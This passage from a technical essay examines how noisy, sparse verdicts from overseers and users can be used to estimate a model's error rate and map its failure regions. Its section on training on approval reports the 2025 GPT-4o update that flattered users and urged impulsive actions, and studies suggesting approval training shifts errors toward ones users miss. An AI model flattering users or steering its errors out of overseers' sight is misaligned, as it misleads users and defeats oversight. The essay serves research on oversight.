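The real data show the same pattern. In one set of averages, about three quarters of the cells with a value between 29% and 43% were cancerous. Recalibrating the average corrects this. For instance, with a = 3 and b = 2.8, an average of 36% becomes 75%, and one of 10% becomes 2%.

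Recalibration leaves the ranking of the cells unchanged as long as a is positive. With the values just given, a threshold of 50% after recalibration is the same as a threshold of 28% before it. The drop in misses therefore comes entirely from a better threshold, much as it does with PLAT, and the analyst needs the gold images to find that threshold. Recalibration also produces probabilities that an analyst can weigh against the harm of a miss. Epping and colleagues didn't recalibrate the average of the raw probabilities, so it's unclear whether recalibrating each person first helped.

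These biases largely carried over to AI models trained on the labels. Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the true answers on new images. When 20% of the gold images were cancerous, the yes/no labels missed 28% of cancerous cells, and the classifiers trained on them missed 24%. Classifiers trained on the twice-recalibrated labels missed the fewest, and their probabilities were by far the closest to the true frequencies. But every group of classifiers gave less accurate probabilities than the labels it was trained on.

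A base rate of 20% is still ten times that of the running example, where only 2% of outputs are wrong. With errors that rare, a developer would probably want balanced gold examples. If half of the gold outputs are wrong but only 2% of real outputs are, the recalibrated log-odds are too high by ln 49, or about 3.9, and the developer has to subtract that amount. Without this correction, a recalibrated probability of 50% would correspond to a true probability of 2%.

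Planted errors may also help reviewers notice only similar errors. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked people to find a letter T among Ls when only 10% of displays contained one. Adding 50 displays with known answers and feedback to 250 real ones improved detection without noticeably raising false alarms. Other remedies have done worse, and Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which neither a forced delay nor live feedback about unsearched areas removed the low-prevalence effect. In a second experiment of their own, people searched for either of two letters, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted displays. A company that plants only factual mistakes in its reviewers' work might therefore leave them no better at noticing a subtle security flaw.

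### What a voluntary report reveals

The participants in these experiments had to judge every case they saw, but most users of a chatbot never give a verdict. A report requires the model to make an error, the user to notice it, and the user to take the trouble to report it. Let x be the base rate of errors, n the probability that a user notices an error, and r the probability that a user who has noticed one reports it. If nobody reports correct outputs, the share of outputs with a report is

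x · n · r.

User reports determine only the product of the model's error rate and the fraction of errors that users report. A report rate of 0.1% could mean that the model errs 2% of the time and users report one error in 20, or that it errs 0.2% of the time and users report half of the errors. Collecting more reports would make the estimate of the 0.1% more precise but would not distinguish between these cases.

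The bias in voluntary feedback is especially harmful when looking for failure regions, because users notice some kinds of error much more easily than others. Code that crashes is obvious, while an invented legal citation can look just like a real one. If users notice none of the errors in a region, they report nothing, just as they would if the model made no errors there.

Users also report correct outputs. Suppose they report 5% of the 200 errors in the running example and 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs. The developer receives 108 reports, 10 of which identify real errors. The other 190 errors are among the 9,892 outputs without a report, where the error rate is 1.9%, almost the same as the overall 2%. The lack of a report is therefore almost no evidence that an output is correct. The number of reports is also a poor measure of progress, because eliminating half of the errors would reduce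 it only from 108 to about 104.

Dawid–Skene can't help here, because each conversation usually has only one user and therefore at most one verdict.

### How many failures do users react to?

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure how often users show any sign that something has gone wrong. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to assess 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and it classified 62,557 as containing a failure. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those and did in 12%, while 9% were mixed.

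The 79% is partly due to short conversations. In 63% of all the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no opportunity to object. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%. The failures are also an AI model's judgements. Two AI annotators agreed on 94% of the basic classifications, but both worked from the same summary of each conversation, which makes agreement easier without making the answers more accurate. When they had only the conversations, they agreed on 86%.

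Newer models fail less often, but users may still not notice when they do. Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the old single-message requests to four newer models, including GPT-5.4. The estimated failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but the great majority of failures were still invisible. That is unsurprising, because no user had replied to the new answers.

The visibility of a failure also depends on the user's skill. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, sorted about 21,000 conversations by how skilfully the user worked with the AI. Among the least skilled users, 24% of conversations contained a failure, and 12% of those failures were visible. Among the most skilled, the figures were 64% and 59%. Skilled users attempted harder tasks, so their higher failure rate is plausible. But visible failures occurred in 2.9% of the least skilled users' conversations (24% × 12%)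 and 38% of the most skilled users' (64% × 59%). A developer who counted only visible failures would conclude that the model failed the most skilled users 13 times as often as the least skilled, when the ratio for all failures was 2.7. The size of this gap is uncertain, because the AI annotator judged skill partly by whether users questioned and refined the answers, which also makes failures visible.

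### Correcting for who reports what

The selective labels problem arises when an earlier decision determines which cases are labeled. A bank, for example, can observe repayment only on the loans it grants. The same problem occurs when reviewers check only the outputs that an automated monitor flags, and in demonstrations, which cover only the situations the demonstrator enters. Every correction for this problem uses an assumption in place of the missing labels.

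Inverse-probability weighting assumes that the analyst can work out each output's chance of receiving a verdict. Each verdict then counts in inverse proportion to that chance. With N outputs, and eᵢ for the chance that output i receives a verdict, the estimated base rate is

x = (1/N) · Σ 1/eᵢ,

where the sum covers only the outputs that users rated as errors.

Suppose the 10,000 outputs consist of 5,000 coding answers, 200 of them wrong, and 5,000 recipes, all correct. Users rate 10% of the coding answers and 1% of the recipes, and their ratings are accurate. The developer receives 550 ratings, 20 of them negative, which suggests an error rate of 3.6%. Weighting each negative coding rating by 10 gives 200 errors in 10,000 outputs, which is the correct rate of 2%.

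This weighting works only if a user's decision to rate a coding answer doesn't depend on whether the answer is wrong. If users rate 30% of the wrong coding answers and 10% of the right ones, the weighted estimate is 5.6%. Every kind of output must also have some chance of being rated, because weighting can't correct for a kind that nobody rates.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, try to relax the assumption. They divide conversations into topics automatically and allow satisfied and dissatisfied users to respond at different rates. Each topic then has three unknowns, namely the share of good answers and the two response rates, but the data supply only two figures, the shares of answers with a thumbs-up and with a thumbs-down. Write q for the share of good answers and k for how many times likelier a dissatisfied user is to respond. Then

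q/(1 − q) = k · (thumbs-up ÷ thumbs-down).

Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system where 34% of ratings were positive but the estimated true quality was 83%. If k were constant, it would have to be about 9.5 to explain the difference. With the same ratings, a k of 5 would imply a quality of 72%, and a k of 20 would imply 91%. The estimated error rate would therefore range from 9% to 28% depending on k, which can't be determined from the ratings alone.

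Their tests confirm that the estimates depend heavily on outside information. They simulated biased feedback on a public dataset, with scores from GPT-4 as the truth. When they gave their model approximate response rates, its estimates were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for the plain average. Without those rates, every version was off by 22 to 33 points. Morandi and Viswanathan say an operator can get the necessary figures from any feedback channel. But the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up depends on q as well as k, so an operator would need some independent estimate of the quality of the model being rated to interpret it. Even an error of 4 points is twice the base rate in the running example.

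Positive-unlabelled learning treats reported outputs as errors and all other outputs as unknown rather than correct. In the simplest version, every report is true and every error has the same chance c of being reported. The probability of a report on a given kind of input is then c times the probability of an error, so a classifier trained to predict reports correctly ranks inputs by how likely the model is to fail on them. Dividing the classifier's predicted probabilities by c gives the error probabilities.

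Jain, White and Radivojac (2016), in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, extend this to false reports. They prove that the base rate is not identifiable in general, but becomes so if neither class of output contains the other as a hidden component. In effect, there must be some kind of output that is always wrong and some kind that is always right. In the running example, users would report 5% of the first kind and 1% of the second. These are the users' sensitivity and false-alarm rate, so the earlier correction formula applies:

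x = (0.0108 − 0.01)/(0.05 − 0.01) = 0.02.

If the model's worst kind of input produced errors only half the time, users would report 3% of those outputs, and the analyst would estimate a base rate of 4% instead of 2%.

The more serious assumption is that the reported errors are a fair sample of all errors. Suppose users notice none of the errors in one region and complain about 1% of its outputs for other reasons. The method can't distinguish this region from one where every output is correct.

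A newer method drops the assumption of equal reporting. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies positive signals, such as a user copying an answer. It assumes that a user copies an answer only if the user likes it and is in the habit of copying answers of that kind. One network estimates the probability of liking and another the probability of acting, both from the conversation. Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of liking and acting, given the feedback, are correct.

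That condition is hard to guarantee, because the feedback again gives only the product of two rates, how often users like an answer and how often they copy one they like. If users copy 8% of a certain kind of answer, they may like 80% and copy 10% of those, or like 10% and copy 80% of those. Two sufficiently flexible networks could learn either explanation. The experiments use simulated copying on existing datasets, so they don't show which explanation the networks would learn from real users.

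### When a developer trains on approval

The bias becomes more dangerous when a developer uses voluntary feedback to train the model. Training can reduce complaints by making the model err less often, or by shifting its errors toward ones that users are less likely to notice or mind.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which this probably happened. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after starting to release it.

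OpenAI believes that the new training changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. Because OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data, its account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

The checks before release had some of the same weakness as the training. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the results of its standard tests were generally good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

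*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in commercial use, describes similar problems at another developer. A model trained to predict thumbs-up ratings agreed well with the team's usual reward model, which scores outputs to train another model, but the predictor proved unsuitable as a direct training target. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, so the predictor favoured long answers over asking. They often gave one at the end of a conversation, when the model was saying something polite, so the predictor also rewarded flattery. After a failed experiment, the team used these predictions only as one of several scores for choosing among candidate answers.

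Even a very accurate predictor of user reactions can have this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will react to an answer with "Love". Across ten past updates, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate. The paper still warns that the score mainly captures a positive tone and recommends using it only alongside checks of accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

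*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that users approve of failures they haven't noticed. The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated, and used an AI classifier to find those that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on the model's advice and there were signs of harm, often including expressions of regret.

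People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did little to encourage or discourage these responses on artificial prompts. Training on a broader set of judgements may therefore avoid some of the harm of training on raw approval, but in that test it didn't correct the model's existing behaviour.

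## How do scattered verdicts become a map of failure regions?

Overseers judge only a small share of what a model does, so an analyst mapping its failures has to predict the rest. This is possible only if errors correlate with something observable about the input, such as its topic or the words in it. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, point out that if the available features don't distinguish errors from correct cases, no algorithm can beat a blind search. Suppose the 200 errors in the running example all involve one programming language, but the analyst has recorded only the length of each request. The flag rate would probably be about 4% at every length, so the map would show no failure regions.

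### A car that has never seen an ambulance

Ramakrishnan and colleagues developed a method for this in their 2018 study of reinforcement-learning agents. Their example is a car that learns to drive in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, it treats an ambulance like any other vehicle and keeps driving when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator would not help, because the car can't distinguish two situations that need different actions.

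Many real situations can therefore look the same to the agent. Let z be a situation as the agent sees it, and π(z) the action it takes there. Let A(r, a) be 1 if action a is unacceptable in the real situation r, and 0 if it is acceptable. Then z is a blind spot if

A(r, π(z)) = 1 for at least one real situation r that looks like z.

The goal is to estimate the probability that each z is a blind spot, so that the agent can ask for help there. The method assumes that blind spots correlate with features the agent does see. For example, a car with no ambulance detector may still register a vehicle's size and colour.

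An overseer who sees the real situation gives verdicts that are noisy from the agent's point of view, because different situations can look the same to the agent. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this state representation noise. If a car can't tell a white van from an ambulance, approval of its behaviour near the van doesn't show whether the same behaviour is acceptable near the ambulance. One "unacceptable" verdict proves that z, the state as the car perceives it, is a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" verdicts can rule it out.

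Action mismatch noise arises when the overseer only demonstrates the task. The agent treats any difference between the overseer's action and its own as a flag, so some flags are false alarms.

### From verdicts to a classifier

The method first combines the verdicts on each situation with the Dawid–Skene model. It uses one confusion matrix for all verdicts, not one per overseer. When the overseer judges the agent's own actions, safe situations never receive a flag, so the false-alarm rate can be fixed at zero. This leaves the base rate of blind spots, x, and the sensitivity, s, which is the chance that a verdict on a blind spot concerns one of its bad real situations. After k clean verdicts and no flags, the probability of a blind spot is

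x(1 − s)ᵏ / [x(1 − s)ᵏ + 1 − x].

If the prior chance that the model errs in a situation (x) is 10%, and each verdict has a 30% chance of flagging such a situation (s), five clean verdicts reduce the probability of error to 1.8%. A single flag raises it to 100%, because these verdicts have no false alarms. A majority vote would label the situation safe if only one of five verdicts flagged it. Demonstrations can produce false alarms, so for those the method estimates the whole confusion matrix.

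To extend the map to situations that nobody judged, Ramakrishnan and colleagues then train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They give more weight to situations whose estimated labels are more certain. They also oversample the rare blind spots, repeating them in the training data until they are as common as safe situations, so that the forest doesn't simply predict "safe" everywhere.

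Like balanced gold examples, oversampling makes the forest's probabilities too high. At a base rate of 2%, a situation with a true probability of 10% would appear to have a probability of 84%. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore set aside 30% of the data and choose the threshold so that the share of it the forest marks as blind spots matches the Dawid–Skene estimate. Any error in that estimate carries over into the threshold.

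### Where each kind of feedback looks

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two video games. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. In the "real" version, the agent should avoid some of the fruit on the right side of the screen, but it can't tell which fruit is bad. In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird between pipes, and flying high near copper pipes brings a heavy penalty, but the agent can't see what a pipe is made of. A program that had learned the real version of each game acted as the overseer.

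The table gives results for a lenient overseer, which objects only to the worst mistakes. The F1 scores are for Catcher situations that the overseer had not judged. The FlappyBird columns give results for an agent that asked for help wherever the classifier predicted a blind spot.

| Feedback | F1 in Catcher | Reward in FlappyBird | How often the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random situations, agent's action judged | 0.70 | – | – |
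| Random situations, overseer's action shown | 0.83 | – | – |
| Corrections while the agent plays | 0.52 | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | 0.27 | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, with mismatches reviewed | 0.15 | −373 | 5% |
| None, agent never asks | – | −316 | 0% |
| None, agent always asks | – | 13 | 100% |

Feedback on random situations gives the best coverage, but people don't normally give feedback that way. Corrections give the next best coverage because the overseer watches the agent follow its own habits, which take it close to bad fruit. An expert demonstrator moves away from bad fruit, so demonstrations contain little information about where the agent would err.

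Reviewing the demonstrations removed their false alarms but made the results worse. In Catcher, the review left few flags to learn from, making it harder to estimate the base rate. In FlappyBird, the review marked the early situations, where the demonstrator flew low, as safe. The agent didn't ask for help there, flew high and received large penalties. This explains why the agent got little help, but not why it did worse than an agent that never asked for help. The published averages have no margins of error, so part of that gap may be due to chance.

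Unreviewed demonstrations had a low F1 but still improved the agent's reward in both games. The classifier treated harmless mismatches as dangerous, so the agent asked for help often and avoided many real dangers as a side effect. When the overseer is strict and accepts only the best action, almost every mismatch is a real error. Under that overseer, corrections and both kinds of demonstration had similar F1 scores in Catcher, from 0.45 to 0.48, while random feedback reached 0.99.

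Dawid–Skene was much better than a majority vote on random situations where the overseer showed only its own action, but no better on demonstrations from a lenient overseer. These tests were also easier than real oversight because the overseer was a program that always judged the real situation correctly. The noise came from what the agent couldn't see and from mismatched actions. The study doesn't show whether the method would work with several people who overlook errors and contradict one another.

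### A better classifier with a worse threshold

In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) replaced the perfect demonstrator in Catcher with one that chose at random among acceptable actions. This created more mismatches, but Dawid–Skene's accuracy rose from 48% to 93%.

With the perfect demonstrator, the agent and the demonstrator always did the same thing in some safe situations and sometimes chose different acceptable actions in others. Dawid–Skene looks for two groups with different flag rates, so it separated the situations with no mismatches from all the rest, including many safe ones. With a more varied demonstrator, all safe situations had some mismatches and blind spots had more, so the two groups it found corresponded to safe situations and blind spots.

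The classifier also became much better at ranking situations by risk, with its chance of ranking a random blind spot above a random safe situation rising from 60% to 96%. But the agent's reward fell from 45 to −10. Dawid–Skene had underestimated the base rate, which set the threshold too high, so the agent asked for help 15% of the time instead of 29%. When the researchers supplied the true base rate, the agent earned much more reward with the varied demonstrations than with the perfect ones.

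In practice, nobody knows the true base rate. In one experiment, spending a third of the budget on perfect demonstrations to estimate it and the rest on varied ones did much better than using varied demonstrations alone. This works because perfect demonstrations lead Dawid–Skene to mark many safe situations as blind spots, which makes the threshold more cautious. An analyst who can check a random sample of situations would get a sounder estimate of the base rate.

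Corrections leave a different gap in the data, because a good overseer steers the agent away before it reaches the most dangerous situations. Those situations never receive a verdict, so an agent that starts near one hasn't learned to ask for help. The 2020 paper uses the collected data to predict where the agent would have gone next, then extends each flag a few steps along that path. In Catcher, this worked about as well as collecting data without correcting the agent's mistakes. The method could also flag safe situations by mistake.

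### Fallible helpers and random slips

In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) allowed the helper to have blind spots too. The agent first learns which features explain the helper's actions and identifies those it had ignored. When the two disagree, the method labels the situation a blind spot of the agent if one of these ignored features is present, and a blind spot of the helper if not. Two random forests then predict where the agent and the helper are each likely to fail, and whichever has the lower predicted risk takes control.

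The choice of features matters a lot. In a driving simulation, the trees were green where the agent had trained and red everywhere else. Without a step that removed irrelevant features, the method treated red trees as a sign of the agent's blind spots and always gave the helper control. An analyst mapping a language model's errors could make the same mistake if, for instance, all the flagged outputs came from one customer who used an unusual format. The helper was again simulated, and the method doesn't handle situations where both the agent and the helper fail.

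Some errors have no pattern at all. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, try to separate these from blind spots by watching someone perform a task. Let b be the set of features the person can't see, and η the share of actions that are random. The observer knows the true situation rᵢ and the person's action aᵢ at each step, and computes

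P(b, η | data) ∝ P(b) · P(η) · ∏ᵢ Σ_z P(z | rᵢ, b) · P(aᵢ | z, η),

where z is what the person takes the situation to be. The person chooses the best action for z with probability 1 − η and a random action otherwise.

An observer that assumes too little noise mistakes random slips for blind spots. If an agent acts randomly 30% of the time, assuming 1% makes each slip seem 30 times less likely than it is. Five slips would seem about 24 million times less likely, so almost any blind spot that accounted for them would seem a better explanation. In a grid game with a colour-blind agent, the observer attributed random moves to extra blind spots when it assumed 1% noise, but identified the true blind spot when it estimated the noise. The noise estimate could still be poor. In a version with 10% noise, the most probable estimate was 40%, though the correct blind spot still had a probability of 70%.

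The paper also tested real people, who prepared dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked identical. About 24% of their actions were errors, and only 7% were due to the salt and sugar. The model identified exactly the right pair of ingredients about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. It did very poorly when set to assume 1% noise. But the observer knew the correct action at every step, which an overseer of a language model often doesn't know.

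### Searching for confident mistakes

The methods so far learn from whatever verdicts are available, but an analyst who can choose what to check next may find failures sooner. Lakkaraju and colleagues designed such a search for "unknown unknowns", cases in which a model is confident and wrong. Someone has to check the model's answers to find these errors, because its confidence scores don't reveal them. In their example, a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats confidently labels a white dog as a cat.

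The search first divides the cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description. It then treats the groups as slot machines with unknown payouts, which is known as a multi-armed bandit problem. After one check in each group, it always picks the group with the highest value of

average payoff so far + √(2 ln T / n),

where n is the number of checks in that group and T is the total. The payoff is 1 for each mistake found and 0 otherwise, minus a charge for the cost of checking. The second term favours groups that the analyst has hardly examined. Ignoring costs, suppose the analyst has made 100 checks. A group with 30 mistakes in 60 checks scores 0.89, while one with a single mistake in four checks scores 1.77 and comes next. Because each check removes a case from its group, the full method gives less weight to older results as the group shrinks.

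Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on film reviews, product reviews and photographs, mostly by removing certain kinds of examples from a classifier's training data. Their groups concentrated the mistakes more than random groups of the same sizes did. On the photographs, the whole search did better than checking random cases, the cases the model was least sure of, or the cases least like its training data. It mostly checked white and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and checked few white cats.

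Every check in these tests returned the true answer. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest repeated labelling for noisy crowds but don't test it. With the overseers in the running example, the difference in flag rate between two groups is only 57% of the difference in error rate. Groups with few errors are hard to single out even with perfect checks. Suppose the 10,000 outputs form 20 groups of 500. The search would soon focus on a group with 40% errors, but would barely favour one with 5%, because the second term is still about 0.19 after the analyst has checked everything.

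### Weak areas of language models

Slice discovery is the usual term for the search for groups of inputs on which a model does badly. Early methods relied on metadata, which is useful only if it includes the relevant categories (*BehaviorBox*, 2025). Newer methods mostly group inputs by their meaning or by a neural network's internal representations. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a method based on concepts that people can name, reports that the number of groups strongly affects the quality of the result, yet researchers often choose it by rule of thumb.

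In Zhang and colleagues' search method, an algorithm picks examples, a person says whether each one belongs to the pattern of interest, and a classifier learns from those labels to recognise the rest. They tested this on online comments, using the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. For comments in a category called "disagree", their best classifier was 85.8% accurate after 250 labels out of a possible 12,504. Picking the examples whose classification was most uncertain worked best.

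Categories based on identity, such as comments about women or Christians, were easy to learn because the comments in each category share vocabulary. Classifiers for some categories based on readers' reactions hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. The experiment tests whether a classifier can learn a category that people have already defined, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. It also treats the person's answers as true. Accuracy is a weak measure if few comments belong to the category.

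*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's results on a benchmark. A language model describes the skill each question requires, and an algorithm groups similar skills into a tree that runs from broad subjects to single questions. EvalTree then moves down the tree and tests whether the tested model's accuracy in each branch is significantly below a chosen level. It reports a branch only if every sub-branch with enough questions is also weak, so it does not call algebra a weakness when the model struggles only with abstract algebra. On one set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini answered 75.1% of questions on combinations and arrangements correctly but only 49.1% of those on geometry that required trigonometry.

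Zeng and colleagues tested EvalTree in three ways. On held-out questions, models scored lower in the weak areas it reported than in those found by two other methods. On artificial results with ten known weaknesses, EvalTree usually recovered the weaknesses better than the other methods did. Finally, they trained a model on new problems aimed at its reported weaknesses. Its accuracy on mathematics problems rose 2.5 times as much as it did after training on general mathematics problems.

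### Regions that appear by chance

A search through many groups will find some that look bad by luck. Suppose the 200 errors in the running example are scattered at random, so there is no failure region to find, and the analyst divides the 10,000 outputs into 100 groups of 100. One overseer would flag about four outputs per group on average, but there is about a 90% chance that at least one group would receive nine or more flags.

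The usual remedy is to limit the false discovery rate, which *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) defines as

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)],

where R is the number of regions reported and V is how many of those are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by computing a p-value for each group, the probability of at least that many flags if the group were ordinary. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most (rank ÷ m) × 5%, and reports every group up to that point. The average share of false regions is then at most 5%, provided that the p-values are valid and not dependent in certain awkward ways.

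This protection makes weaker regions hard to detect. With 100 groups and one real region, the region's p-value has to be below about 0.0005, which requires 13 flags in 100 outputs. A region where 40% of outputs are wrong would get about 26 flags and pass. A region where 10% are wrong, five times the usual rate, would get about nine on average and reach 13 only 9% of the time. If the analyst first combines verdicts, counting only outputs that at least two of the three overseers flagged, the same region would pass about 36% of the time.

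EvalTree doesn't correct for the number of branches it tests. Zeng and colleagues leave users to allow for this when they choose the accuracy level. *SubROC* (2025), a stricter method for yes-or-no classifiers, searches for weak groups in one part of the data and tests them on another. For each group, it draws 1,000 random sets of the same size and class balance to see how often chance alone produces such a result. It then corrects for the number of groups tested, allowing for overlap between them. *Measurement Under Selection* also requires regions to be proposed and validated separately, and screens proposed explanations against decoys.

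An analyst who can run the model again can generate new outputs for the test. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) defines a task in which an algorithm may send a model a limited number of prompts and must return general patterns, not single examples, with the false discovery rate as the measure of reliability. It might test the hypothesis that the model's summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words at most 20% of the time. A program can count words, but testing whether a summary is accurate would require new verdicts from overseers.

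| Method | Test | Verdicts | Protection against chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2018 | Two games with known blind spots | Noisy | Scores on unjudged situations, no test of each region |
| Lakkaraju and colleagues | Classifiers with gaps in their training data | Always true | More checks in promising groups |
| Zhang and colleagues | Categories defined by people | Treated as true | Accuracy on held-out comments |
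| Zeng and colleagues | Held-out questions and planted weaknesses | Correct answers or preferences | Significance tests without correction |
| *SubROC* | Yes-or-no classifiers | Dataset labels | Separate data and corrected tests |

None of these methods both models noisy verdicts and corrects for the number of regions it examines. Doing both would still not be enough if overseers are unreliable on particular kinds of input. Suppose the model has its usual 2% error rate on one group of inputs, but the overseers' false-alarm rate there is 8% instead of the usual 3%. That group would receive about as many flags as a group with the usual false-alarm rate where 10% of outputs are wrong. If the same overseers judged new outputs from the group, their verdicts would seem to confirm that it is a failure region.

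Zeng and colleagues found what appears to be a real example on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. EvalTree identified sensitive communication as a weakness of GPT-4, where it ranked well below much weaker models. Many of the requests in that category were toxic, and the consistent pattern in the votes came from voters' tendency to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

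## What happens when overseers make the same mistakes?

The voters who preferred compliant answers on Chatbot Arena shared a bias, so more votes from similar people would only have reinforced it. Shared mistakes are also a problem for reliability models, because those models treat agreement as a sign of accuracy.

In the running example, suppose that 98 outputs, or 1% of the correct ones, share a harmless feature, such as an unusual but valid coding style, that makes all three overseers raise a false alarm. On everything else, the overseers err independently, as before. By the earlier covariance formula, the feature gives each pair of overseers a covariance of about 0.009, compared with about 0.006 for the 200 real errors. The feature's covariance is larger, even though it is only about half as common as the errors, because the overseers flag it every time.

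The table shows the average verdicts and what the Dawid–Skene model would infer from them.

| Flags out of three | Errors | Correct outputs | True probability of error | Dawid–Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 8,855 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 58 | 822 | 6.6% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 86 | 25 | 77% | 75% |
| 3 | 43 | 98 | 31% | 99.8% |

A unanimous flag is now much weaker evidence of an error than a split vote, but the model infers an error from it with near certainty. It also estimates each overseer's sensitivity at 83%, but the true value is 60%. A test of fit would not reveal these mistakes, because with three overseers the wrong parameters reproduce these frequencies exactly.

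Estimated sensitivity can be even higher when the overseers are worse. If each caught only 20% of the real errors, the model would estimate their sensitivity at 95%, because most of the outputs it classified as errors would have the misleading feature.

Adding one good overseer doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a fourth overseer catches 90% of errors, flags 0.5% of correct outputs and isn't misled by the feature. Dawid–Skene would estimate the fourth overseer's sensitivity at barely more than 50% and the three misled overseers' sensitivity at about 72%. EM converges to these estimates even if it starts from the true error rates. When the three misled overseers flag an output and the fourth clears it, Dawid–Skene puts the probability of an error above 99%, although only about 4% of such outputs are wrong.

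Shared misses are even harder to notice. Suppose all three overseers catch the same 120 errors and miss the same 80. Each still has a sensitivity of 60%, but Dawid–Skene would estimate it at almost 100% and the base rate at 1.2%, because the 80 missed errors look just like correct outputs. Overseers can miss the same errors because they share a blind spot or because the task is too difficult for all of them.

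Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found signs of the same failure in real verdicts. They asked language models whether claims were true, then used Dawid–Skene to estimate how often each model accepted false ones. Two models can't jointly accept more false claims than the better of them accepts alone. But on claims about film reviews, the measured rate at which both models accepted false claims was higher than the better model's estimated rate in 51 of 78 pairs, so those estimates were too low.

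### How many independent votes a panel contains

Statisticians often express dependence as an effective number of votes. Suppose k judges have equally variable errors, with variance σ², and each pair of judges has an error correlation of φ. The variance of their average error is σ²[1 + (k − 1)φ]/k. For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

When the correlation between judges' errors differs from pair to pair, analysts usually use the average, φ. As the number of judges, k, grows, the effective number of independent judges, n, approaches 1/φ, so adding judges with the same average correlation eventually contributes almost nothing.

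Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges classified how short texts relate, for example whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets, and 100 people had labelled each item. On the main dataset, MNLI, the average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges provided 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. The first five judges already provided about 2.0 on average.

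Kohli also simulated how accurate a majority vote would be if the judges kept their individual error rates but erred independently. The table includes a fourth dataset, RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Dawid–Skene | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 70.7% | 94.0% |
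| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Dawid–Skene did worse than a majority vote on MNLI and did best on AlphaNLI, where it closed about 11% of the gap between a majority vote and independent voting. Weighting judges by their accuracy helped even less, even though it used reference labels to choose the weights. A third method, which used reference labels to give less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

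The reference label on the first three datasets is a human majority, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. All nine judges disagreed with the reference on 51 MNLI items, and on 22 of these, fewer than half of the people had chosen the reference label. Kohli also deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But ambiguity can't explain all of the shared errors, because the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. The result was similar on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

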